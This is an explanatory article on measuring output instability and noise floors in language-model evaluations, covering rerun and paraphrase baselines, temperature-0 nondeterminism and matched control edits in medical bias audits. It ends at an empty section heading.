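# Measuring output instability and noise floors in language model evaluations

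## Why a changed answer is not yet evidence of an effect

To find out whether a language model treats people differently by gender, race or age, researchers often change that attribute in the prompt, keep everything else the same, and count how often the answer changes. But the answer can also change when someone runs the same prompt again or rewords it without altering its meaning. Evaluators therefore need to know the noise floor, which is the amount of output change to expect when the factor under study has no effect.

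A medical experiment gives an idea of how high that floor can be. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used MedQA, a benchmark of medical questions that each describe a patient and offer four answers. They kept the 919 questions that relate to diagnosis and in which gender has no bearing on the answer. They then swapped every gender term ("he" for "she", "male" for "female") and compared the models' answers before and after. One of the two models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions.

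The 8B model changed its answer on 137 questions, about one in seven, when the patient's gender was swapped. As a control, Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about as much text as the gender swap had. The 8B model then changed its answer on 130 questions (14.1%). The difference of seven questions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the 137 changes are not by themselves evidence that the model's diagnoses depend on gender.

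The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was more stable. Its answers changed on 7.4% of the questions (68) after the gender swap and on 6.0% (55) after the paraphrase. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.038). The raw rate therefore greatly overstates the effect of the gender swap for both models, since rewording alone produces most of the changes, but the larger model still shows an effect above the baseline. A second measure, which compares each model's probabilities over the four answers rather than its answers, led to the same conclusions (p = 0.285 for the smaller model and p = 0.016 for the larger). Yang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the noise floors of two open models do not apply to other systems.

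The control is needed because changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, and the model may react to either. Yang and colleagues call this a compound treatment, a term from causal inference. Attributing the changed answers to gender requires an estimate of how the change in wording alone would have affected them.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

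$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant with four possible next steps. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The software then samples one option at random according to these probabilities, so more than one run in three does something other than look up the order. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order to 86.9%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45.3%. At temperature 0, the software normally takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling.

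The model adds each chosen token to the text before computing scores for the next one, so one different token early on can change the rest of the output. Models like DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so their outputs can diverge at many points.

When only two answers matter, evaluators often use the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At a temperature of 1, this equals the difference between the two logits, which is 1.15 for looking up the order against escalating the case. Log-odds of 0 mean the two answers are equally likely. Log-odds also help to explain why harmless edits can flip an answer when the two answers are almost equally likely. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of "yes" against "no" by 0.5. If they were 3.0 before the edit, the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 92% and "yes" remains the likelier answer. If they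 were 0.1, it falls from 52% to 40% and "no" becomes the likelier answer.

A case is one independent evaluation item, such as a MedQA question, together with all its edited versions and repeated runs. A targeted edit is a change to the prompt meant to alter only the factor under study, here the patient's gender. The flip rate is the share of compared pairs in which the model's categorical answer differs.

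Published flip rates do not always use that last definition. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that interpret images, counts a question as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the answer. Under that rule, five paraphrases that each flip 14% of answers would give a flip rate of 53% if the flips were independent. On a subset of 500 questions, *PSF-Med* ranked the models in the same order under a pairwise count, so the choice of definition may matter little for comparing models within a study, though it matters a great deal for comparing percentages between studies.

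### Where the variation comes from

Repeated sampling is the most familiar source of variation in a model's answers. At any temperature above 0, two runs of the same prompt can produce different tokens. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and notes that averaging over many runs reduces it.

The serving system, the software and hardware that run the model, adds variation even at temperature 0 because traffic on the server slightly alters the arithmetic (Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the full account). Changing only the inference backend, the program that executes the model, moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points in a study cited in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026). The sampling settings and serving system together make up the decoding configuration.

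The next source of variation is wording, which here includes layout. The paraphrased MedQA questions are one example. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's accuracy varied by 76 percentage points depending on formatting alone.

The choice of cases would create uncertainty even if every answer were perfectly repeatable. Wang gives the example of two models that never change their answers to the same 100 true-or-false questions, with one getting 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind could still reverse the order, since the draw of questions alone gives a score near 50 a standard deviation of 5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats evaluation questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. A hospital cares about the 919 MedQA questions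 only to the extent that they represent other patients.

Grading can also add noise. Multiple-choice answers are simple to grade, but many evaluators use a second language model to judge free text, which adds its own instability. Messing had three judge models rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark and split the variance in the ratings by source. Differences between judges, including their disagreements over particular items and their reactions to particular prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80%. The main source of noise evidently depends on the evaluation, so it is risky to reuse a figure from a different one. The wording of the judge's instructions can also matter. In a small test on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that switching to an equivalent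 instruction changed the majority verdict on several of them.

Finally, the model itself may change between dates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes monitoring 189 commercial access points to language models every hour for more than four months and finding 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. According to earlier work reviewed in *Silent Updates* (2026), providers often don't tell users about such changes. Drift is any change in a system's outputs between dates, whether caused by chance or by a change in the system.

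Evaluators can measure a noise floor in two ways, which capture different kinds of variation. Running an identical prompt repeatedly gives the rerun floor, and rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning gives the paraphrase floor.

| Source of variation | Rerun floor | Paraphrase floor |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Captures it | Captures it, mixed with wording |
| Serving system | Captures it if the reruns meet the same serving conditions as the evaluation | The same, mixed with wording |
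| Wording | Misses it | Captures it |
| Choice of cases | Misses it | Misses it |
| Grader | Captures only run-to-run variation, if the grader scores each output afresh | The same, mixed with wording |
| Changes to the model over time | Misses them if all runs fall close together | The same |

The paraphrase floor includes sampling noise because each reworded prompt is also a new run. Yang and colleagues report no rerun floor for MedQA, so their figures don't show how much of the 14.1% comes from the new wording and how much the 8B model would have produced if rerun on the original questions. They measured both floors on another medical dataset, where 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model exceeded the rerun floor. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase floor, although the two tests used different statistics.

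*JudgeSense* (2026) compares 25 judge models' self-agreement across two wordings of an instruction with their self-agreement on repeated runs of the identical prompt. Rewording lowered agreement below this baseline on all four tasks. One judge appeared less sensitive to wording when it ran inside an agent harness, software that lets a model act in several steps, than when the evaluators called it directly. This happened because its agreement on the identical prompt had fallen more than its agreement across wordings. A small gap between the two measures can therefore reflect a high noise floor rather than low sensitivity to wording.

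### Reading the MedQA numbers

The p-value is the probability of an excess at least as large as the observed one if gender swaps flipped answers no more often than paraphrases do. Chance alone would produce a gap of seven or more questions in roughly one experiment in four for the 8B model, and a gap of 13 or more in about one in 26 for the 70B model. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the 70B result passes narrowly. The test counted only gaps in which gender swaps flipped more answers than paraphrases, and counting gaps in both directions would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.08.

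A confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the data; a 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A normal approximation based on the published p-value gives an interval of roughly −1.6 to +3.1 percentage points for the 8B model's excess. That range includes both zero and an excess four times the one observed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas for such intervals become unreliable with fewer than a few hundred cases. Many bias audits are that small.

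The comparison is paired because every MedQA question went through both the gender swap and the paraphrase. A question that flips under any edit therefore adds to both counts and cancels out of the difference. If the two flip rates had come from separate sets of 919 questions, the standard error of their difference (its typical chance variation) would be about 1.6 percentage points. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 1.2 points, which suggests that roughly half of the questions that flipped under the gender swap also flipped under the paraphrase.

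Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If gender swaps truly added 1.4 percentage points to the 8B model's flip rate, the excess observed in the 70B model, the test would have reached significance only about three times in ten, by the same approximation. The 8B result is weak evidence that gender swaps don't affect the model's answers, and it does not show that the smaller model is less sensitive to gender than the larger one.

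## Measuring how often a model disagrees with itself

To measure the rerun floor, an evaluator fixes the prompt and the decoding configuration, runs each case several times and counts how often two runs of the same case give different answers. Each run needs its own conversation, since an earlier answer in the context could influence the next one. The evaluator compares every pair of runs, so ten runs of a case give 45 pairs.

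The prompt has to be identical in every token across runs, and this needs to be checked. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, prompts that were meant to be identical contained different dates, and this alone produced divergence of up to 37.6% between machines. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure other causes of divergence.

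### The estimator

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and answers yes in $k$ of $R$ runs. Every "yes" run disagrees with every "no" run, so $k(R-k)$ pairs disagree out of $R(R-1)/2$. The estimated floor for that case is

$$\hat{f} = \frac{k(R-k)}{R(R-1)/2}$$

If a model answers yes in three of ten runs and no in the other seven, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, a rate of 0.47. The average of this rate over all cases is the evaluation's rerun floor.

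If the model answers yes with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, because the answers can be yes then no, or no then yes. Each of the 45 pairs has this same probability of disagreeing, so the share of pairs that disagree is an unbiased estimate, meaning it is right on average. Putting the observed share of yes answers straight into $2p(1-p)$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. With three yes answers in ten runs, this method gives 0.42. Its average is $(R-1)/R$ times the true value, where $R$ is the number of runs per case, so with two runs it is half the true value.

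If a model gives one of two possible answers 90% of the time, two independent runs on the same question are expected to give different answers 18% of the time. This expected disagreement is highest, at 50%, when both answers are equally likely. For questions with more than two possible answers, it is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. If a targeted edit has no effect on a case, the answers before and after the edit should still differ at this rate, which is the noise floor for the flip rate.

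Some studies instead report the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all runs give the same answer. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure. The rate falls as the number of runs grows, so readers can't compare it across studies with different numbers of runs. If a model gives the same answer to a question nine times in ten, all its answers match 59% of the time over five runs and only 35% of the time over ten, while its pairwise disagreement stays at 18%.

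A model's overall result can stay the same while its individual answers change, as long as equally many cases change from yes to no as from no to yes. A stable overall result therefore does not imply a low floor. Omar and colleagues reran 100 emergency cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual answers may still have changed often.

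### The floor of a clinical agent

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the pairwise procedure to a clinical agent, a system that makes several decisions in sequence about one patient. They used sixteen synthetic patient descriptions (vignettes), most of which they wrote to range from clear to borderline cases. For each vignette, the model set the urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed, and completed the documentation. Their test software, FairMedAgent, recorded six yes-or-no actions, such as admitting the patient or prescribing an opioid. Five models ran every vignette ten times, and a sixth ran each one six times.

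The primary model, which the calling software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, disagreed with itself in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7%. The noise floor was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care, 2.5% for opioids, about 7.5% for both referral and high urgency, 14.2% for admission, and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. An evaluator who compared the flip rate for intensive care with the pooled 8.7% would be using a baseline about four times the correct one.

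The disagreement was also concentrated in a minority of cases. Sixteen vignettes and six actions make 96 cases, and in 75 of them the model made the same decision in all ten runs. In the other 21, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. A low floor can therefore mean that the cases were easy. It also doesn't show that the model's decisions are good, because a model that makes the same mistake in every run has a floor of zero.

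Later decisions depend on earlier ones. If the model orders different tests in two runs, it gets different results and may prescribe differently. The noise floor for a late action therefore includes instability from earlier steps. This is appropriate for judging the whole agent, but it doesn't isolate the instability of the prescribing step.

#### Why the interval must resample cases

The 4,320 pairs contain much less information than 4,320 independent pairs would. Each run appears in nine pairs, so one unusual run changes nine comparisons, and all the pairs come from only sixteen patients. Treating the pairs as independent would give a 95% interval of about 7.8% to 9.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues report an interval of 5.6% to 11.7%, which is more than three times as wide.

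They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The software draws sixteen vignettes at random from the original sixteen, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the runs and actions of each vignette together and recalculates the floor. After 5,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. More runs would make the figure for these sixteen vignettes more precise but would add no information about other patients.

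Even this interval has limited meaning, because Bellibatlu and colleagues chose the vignettes by design rather than at random from a population of patients. The intervals for single actions are also very wide. The interval for caution with controlled substances runs from 6.4% to 29.6%, and the intervals for four of the six actions include zero.

#### What four vignettes suggested

An earlier round of the study used only four vignettes and gave a floor of 13.6%, with an interval of 6.3% to 20.9%. Two of the six actions never changed, and the ranking of the other four was very different from the later one. The model's urgency category flipped in exactly the vignettes where its numerical urgency score varied most, which seemed to explain the instability. With sixteen vignettes this relationship reversed, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the explanation.

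They then took the sixteen vignettes in one random order and recalculated the floor as they added more. The first four gave 3.9%, the first eight 6.2%, the first twelve 9.4% and all sixteen 8.7%. Two different sets of four vignettes had therefore produced floors of 3.9% and 13.6%. The estimate had not clearly settled at sixteen, so anyone planning a larger study around the 8.7% should expect it to change.

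#### When the output is badly defined

Advising caution with controlled substances had the highest floor and the vaguest definition of the actions. The urgency scale follows a published triage handbook and the choice of painkiller follows published guidance, but the prompt gave no criteria for when to advise caution. The model's answers may have varied because some patients were difficult to judge or because it interpreted the question differently in different runs, and the data can't separate these explanations. The same action was the noisiest for three of the six models. Leaving it out lowers the primary model's floor from 8.7% to 6.8%.

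An evaluator can check for this problem before running anything by asking whether two careful people with the same instructions would know what counts as a yes. If they wouldn't, a high noise floor may need to be fixed with a better definition, because more runs would only measure the ambiguity more precisely.

#### Six models, six floors

| Model | Runs | Rerun floor (95% interval) | Noisiest action |
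|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 10 | 2.5% (0.4–5.5) | Controlled-substance caution |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 6.7% (3.7–9.6) | Controlled-substance caution |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 8.7% (5.6–11.7) | Controlled-substance caution |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | 9.5% (6.8–12.6) | High urgency |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 21.5% (18.1–24.8) | High urgency |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 10 | 23.7% (19.4–28.4) | Referral |

The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, are at opposite ends of the table. Mistral's referral decisions never changed, while Phi-3 mini's differed in 44% of pairs. A noise floor measured on one model is therefore a poor estimate of another's, even on the same cases.

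The ranking also reflects differences in settings, because each model ran at its own defaults. Bellibatlu and colleagues could not see the settings of the two Claude models or verify which models they were. When a local model produced output in the wrong format, the software retried once at a temperature of 0.2 without recording the retry, so the settings were not entirely fixed. After six runs, the models seemed to fall into two groups with similar noisy actions, but this pattern disappeared when five of the models reached ten runs.

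### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Setting the temperature to 0 ends random sampling, but it does not always remove the rerun floor. In 2024, Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each task ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions.

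The wording of the outputs changed much more than the answers did. On a task about humorous changes to film titles and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 95% of the questions, but the full text was not identical across runs on any of them. Studies that count changed text, such as *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026), therefore can't provide a noise floor for an evaluation that counts changed answers.

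#### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store the numbers in a model with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 is 1,000 when added from left to right, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A language model adds thousands of terms to compute each logit, often in BF16, a 16-bit format that holds only two or three significant digits.

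These differences are tiny, and they matter mainly when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same model wrote two different answers to the same question at temperature 0. Where the answers diverged, one computation gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

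Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities of individual tokens on several GPUs and found that probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

#### Why the order changes

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide long sums differently depending on the batch size, because different divisions are faster for small and large batches. One user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

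Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Thinking Machines argue that scheduling is rarely the cause, since the kernels that generate text normally avoid operations whose order depends on it. They repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical results. On their account, a server would return the same outputs if it received the same set of requests, but a user can't control what others send. This would explain why Atil and colleagues got perfectly repeatable outputs from a small Llama model on their own machines, without the optimizations that commercial servers use.

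Hardware also affects a model's output. Software libraries select different kernels for different GPUs, and the specialised circuits that multiply matrices handle rounding differently between chip generations, as Cooper and colleagues explain. Yuan and colleagues tested twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size at temperature 0. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve. The standard deviation was 1 point on the larger MATH500 benchmark, so a large part of the variation on AIME reflects how few problems it contains. Calculating in the more precise 32-bit format eliminated the variation on AIME.

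Server load alone has a smaller effect. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, and found different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). An evaluator who ran the original prompts when the server was quiet and the edited ones when it was busy would count such changes as flips. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend mixing the original and edited prompts in random order and recording the time of each run.

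#### What determinism costs

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. With these kernels, Thinking Machines got the same output on every repeated run, but a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The deterministic modes now available in the serving programs SGLang and vLLM can cause a much larger slowdown. In tests by Xin and colleagues, they took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, depending on the program and the load.

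Deterministic inference can slow requests from people who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven simultaneous requests required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and total throughput fell by 56%. Newer methods cause smaller slowdowns. Xin and colleagues fix in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch, which raised the time per token by only 4% to 17%. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and reports a slowdown of 5.4% to 6.9%. The methods' own developers measured these figures on a few open models.

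An evaluator who runs an open model can adopt such methods, though results may still differ on another type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues have built kernels whose results agree exactly across three generations of chips, but these cover only the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Users of commercial models have to accept whatever the provider runs. They can't even choose the temperature for some models, including GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

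#### How much of the floor remains

Bellibatlu and colleagues reran their four local models five times at temperature 0 on a laptop. Llama, Mistral and Qwen showed no disagreement across runs. Phi-3 mini's noise floor fell from 23.8% to 2.7%, and the study does not explain the remaining disagreement.

A bootstrap understates the uncertainty in the zeros, because resampling sixteen vignettes without any disagreement always gives zero. If the vignettes were a random sample, the result would still be compatible with some disagreement in up to about one in six similar cases. However, based on the explanation by Thinking Machines, we would expect repeatable outputs on a laptop with no other users.

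Results differed on a commercial server, where Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-20b through Groq's service. At temperature 0, 22 of 960 pairs disagreed, a floor of 2.3% with an interval of 0 to 5.2%. The service returned 48 different system configuration identifiers across 400 calls, so the requests probably did not all run under the same conditions. At temperature 1, the same model had a floor of 10.0%, so temperature 0 removed about three quarters of the disagreement.

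Other evaluations gain less from temperature 0. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran reasoning strategies, which often combine many model calls to solve one problem, 30 times each. For the combinations of strategy and benchmark it tested at several temperatures, scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. Output length may explain the difference, since each additional token is another chance for a near-tie to go the other way. Consistent with this, Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs went with lower agreement, and the Groq test used a low reasoning setting. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

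Temperature 0 also changes what an evaluator is testing. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and changing the patient's gender raises the probability of "admit" from 49% to 51%. In a deployed system that samples its answers, this would affect about one patient in fifty, but at temperature 0 the answer would flip every time. A change from 55% to 95% would affect many patients in the deployed system but wouldn't flip the answer at temperature 0. An audit should therefore use the same temperature as the deployed system.

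### What majority voting does

Another way to reduce the floor is to run each prompt several times and keep the most common answer. To measure how stable such votes are, Bellibatlu and colleagues split the primary model's ten runs into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and compared the two majority answers each time. Five-run votes lowered the floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (interval 18% to 64%), and three-run votes lowered it to 6.3%.

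Voting removes so little disagreement because it works best where the model is already fairly consistent. If the probability of a yes is 90%, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while two majority votes of five runs each disagree only 1.7% of the time. At 60%, voting lowers disagreement only from 48% to 43%, and at 50% it doesn't help. The primary model disagreed with itself on 21 combinations of vignette and action, and on 11 of these it answered yes in three to seven of ten runs. Among the local models, voting reduced disagreement by between 8% (Mistral) and 47% (Llama), and Mistral's interval includes zero.

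A system that takes a vote can also respond differently to a patient's gender than one that answers once. If a targeted edit raises the probability of a yes from 50% to 60%, the probability that a vote of five returns yes rises from 50% to 68%. If the edit raises it from 10% to 20%, the vote's probability rises only from about 1% to 6%. Voting enlarges differences between groups when the model is undecided and shrinks them when the action is rare. If the deployed system answers only once, an audit based on votes could miss a bias in rare decisions that affects its patients, so voting belongs in an audit only when the deployed system also votes.

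## Building a paraphrase baseline

The rerun floor doesn't include variation caused by changes in wording, which can be far larger than the variation between runs. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It succeeded in 85.6% of 250 simulated attempts with the original instructions and in 83.6% when they reran them. With paraphrased instructions, it succeeded in 47.6%.

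OpenVLA is an extreme case, because its developers fine-tuned it on a single fixed instruction for each task. More runs don't solve the problem, because a paraphrase that misleads the model does so in every run. In the experiment, Li and colleagues sampled four actions at each step from the same paraphrase and executed the one closest to the others. This removed some random variation and raised the success rate to 58.0%, which was still 27.6 points below the rate with the original instructions.

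### Why a targeted edit is a compound treatment

A gender swap is a compound treatment because it also changes the wording. This would be harmless if all versions of a treatment had the same effect, an assumption that causal inference researchers call treatment variation irrelevance. The assumption fails for weight loss, for example. Losing ten kilograms through exercise affects health differently from losing them through illness, so losing ten kilograms has no single effect on health.

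An evaluator can also vary gender in a prompt in several ways, such as replacing "28F" with "28M", changing every pronoun, or adding a line that states the patient's gender. If a model's responses differ between these versions, a result from one of them doesn't measure the effect of gender in general.

Yang and colleagues list three ways to deal with this problem. Researchers can define the treatment so precisely that the remaining differences between versions don't matter, try many versions and show that the effect stays the same, or estimate an average effect across versions. They use a form of the third approach, asking whether the targeted edit changes outputs more than harmless rewording does. The comparison works only if the rewording affects the model about as much as the incidental part of the targeted edit does, so the two edits should at least be similar in size.

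### Constructing a matched paraphrase

The procedure has six steps:

1. Measure the targeted edit. Count the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original prompt into the edited one (the Levenshtein distance), and divide it by the number of tokens in the original.
2. Ask a separate language model to reword the original prompt, keeping its meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
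3. Measure the paraphrase in the same way, and accept its size if it is within 0.5 percentage points of the target.
4. If it misses, tell the paraphrasing model what share it changed and ask again, up to 50 times. If no attempt is close enough, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.
5. Check that the paraphrase still means the same as the original.
6. Record the share of tokens changed, the number of attempts and every case without an acceptable paraphrase.

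The first four steps and their limits come from Yang and colleagues, who used GPT-5.2 to write the paraphrases. Their loop measures size automatically but relies on the paraphrasing instruction to preserve meaning, so an evaluator needs the fifth step. The token count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Different models use different tokenizers, so in one experiment Yang and colleagues matched the paraphrases separately for each model.

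They applied the procedure to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with edited versions. In one description, a 28-year-old woman asks in 58 tokens why her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, or 1.7% of the text. On its first attempt, GPT-5.2 also changed one token, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in "a somewhat intense ache". In a text this short, changing a second token would exceed the tolerance of half a percentage point.

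#### Why the sizes should match

To test whether larger changes in wording flip more answers, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase the 100 descriptions with 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of tokens changed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then read the paraphrases and answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient needed a visit to a clinic or emergency department. It stayed flat on the third question, about tests and referrals, because the model answered yes for 99 of the 100 original descriptions and almost none of those decisions were close.

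The evidence is limited, since an increase of eight points here means eight patients, and the same patients appear in both results. But a much larger experiment found a similar pattern. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded benchmark problems for eight models and used the change in length as a rough measure of how much each rewording changed the problem. Rewordings that kept the length about the same turned 19.6% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 28.9% for those that shortened the problem and 34.7% for those that more than doubled its length.

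An evaluator who compares a gender swap that changes 2% of tokens with a paraphrase that changes 40% is likely to set the noise floor too high and miss a real effect. Comparing a heavy rewrite with a light paraphrase is likely to set the floor too low, so that noise is mistaken for an effect.

#### How closely they matched in practice

Small edits are easier to match than large ones. Of the 157 MedPerturb paraphrases with a target of at most 5% of tokens, 97.5% came within half a point of the target, as did all 47 with targets between 5% and 20%. Above 20%, only 43 of 196 (22%) did.

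Almost all the large targets came from two style edits. One added uncertain phrases such as "maybe" and "I think", and the other added exclamations and expressive language. Counting inserted tokens, these edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained, and in one case more than five times as many.

Every miss fell below the target because the procedure favors attempts below it. This lowers the floor, so Yang and colleagues point out that it could help explain why an edit exceeded the floor, but not why one failed to. It hardly matters for their gender edits, where 196 of 200 paraphrases were within the tolerance. It matters more for the expressive language edit, the only one that significantly exceeded this baseline. But half of that edit's paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target, so Yang and colleagues doubt that the mismatch accounts for the result.

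The description of the woman who sneezes also shows that a large target can lead the model to add clinically relevant details. The expressive version required 222 token changes, and after 50 attempts the closest paraphrase below that target had 142. To reach 142, GPT-5.2 added that the pain was more of an ache than a sharp stab and had the patient ask whether she should consider it urgent. Either addition could reasonably change a decision about whether she needs care.

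### Is a paraphrase the right comparison for one word?

The case for a paraphrase baseline is weakest when the targeted edit is a single word. Changing "28F" to "28M", for example, changes only the patient's stated gender. A critic could say that there is no incidental rewording to subtract, so any change in the output beyond the rerun floor is an effect of the stated gender. Even if a synonym would have changed the advice equally often, that doesn't help the patient who gets different advice.

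Yang and colleagues accept that a one-word swap can be a well-defined treatment at the token level, but they argue that its effect on how the model interprets the prompt is still ambiguous, because the new word also brings different grammatical relations and statistical associations. They call the paraphrase "just one specific choice of null" and insist only that evaluators compare their results with some reference.

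Each side is right about a different claim. An evaluator needs only the rerun floor to show that a model's answers change when one field of a form changes from F to M. An evaluator who claims that the model is especially sensitive to gender must also show that other small edits have less effect. A flip rate doesn't measure the direction of the flips, so the model may treat men and women differently even if the gender swap flips no more answers than a paraphrase does. The swap could flip answers in only one direction, while the paraphrase flips them in both.

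Matching the number of tokens also doesn't make two words equally important. A patient's sex is relevant to many diagnoses, whereas "somewhat" rarely is. For edits this small, a control that changes a similar kind of word may be more informative.

### Other control edits

| Control edit | What it controls for | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Matched paraphrase | The amount of text changed | The position and kind of the changed words |
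| Fixed irrelevant sentence | The presence of extra text | The size of the edit and the rewording of existing text |
| Sham attribute | A change to a personal detail in the same position | Rewording elsewhere, such as changed pronouns |
| Rare token | The unfamiliarity of the new word | Its meaning and associations |
| Several paraphrases per case | The luck of drawing one particular wording | The same things as a single matched paraphrase |

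A fixed sentence is the easiest control to build. Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of each MedPerturb description. An evaluator can check one sentence by hand and needs no paraphrasing model, but the sentence stays the same length regardless of the size of the edit it is compared with. It adds about ten tokens to the 58-token description, many more than the gender swap changes and far fewer than the expressive rewrite does.

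The choice of baseline can change the result. On the question about managing at home, adding uncertain phrases flipped the 8B model's answers 12 percentage points more often than adding the fixed sentence did, but no more often than the matched paraphrases did.

A sham attribute is a personal detail that should not affect the answer. Yang and colleagues checked their method with one by adding a year to each patient's age and asking the models whether the patient was male. The flip rate was two points lower than with matched paraphrases for the 8B Llama model and the same for a 70B version. Changing "28F" to "29F" is a close control for changing "28F" to "28M" because both alter the same part of the text. The detail must be irrelevant to the question, however, and a year of age can matter if it takes a patient past the threshold for a screening test.

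A rare-token control accounts for the fact that words for different groups are not equally common. "Non-binary" appears much less often in ordinary text than "male", and a tokenizer may split it into more pieces. If a model's answers change when "non-binary" replaces "male", the cause could be the group or the rarity of the word. Putting an equally uncommon but irrelevant word, perhaps "left-handed", in the same place would help separate these two causes. The match can only be approximate, because a word's frequency and its meaning are hard to vary independently.

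Using several paraphrases shows whether the output for a case changes with rewording in general or only with one unlucky wording. If an evaluator writes each paraphrase in a male and a female version that differ only in the gender terms, the comparisons also show whether the effect of gender persists when the surrounding text changes. This applies the second of the three approaches from causal inference, in which researchers vary the versions of a treatment. It doesn't remove the ambiguity of the gender terms themselves, and it doubles the number of prompts, so four wordings of each case require eight prompts before any reruns.

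### How paraphrases fail

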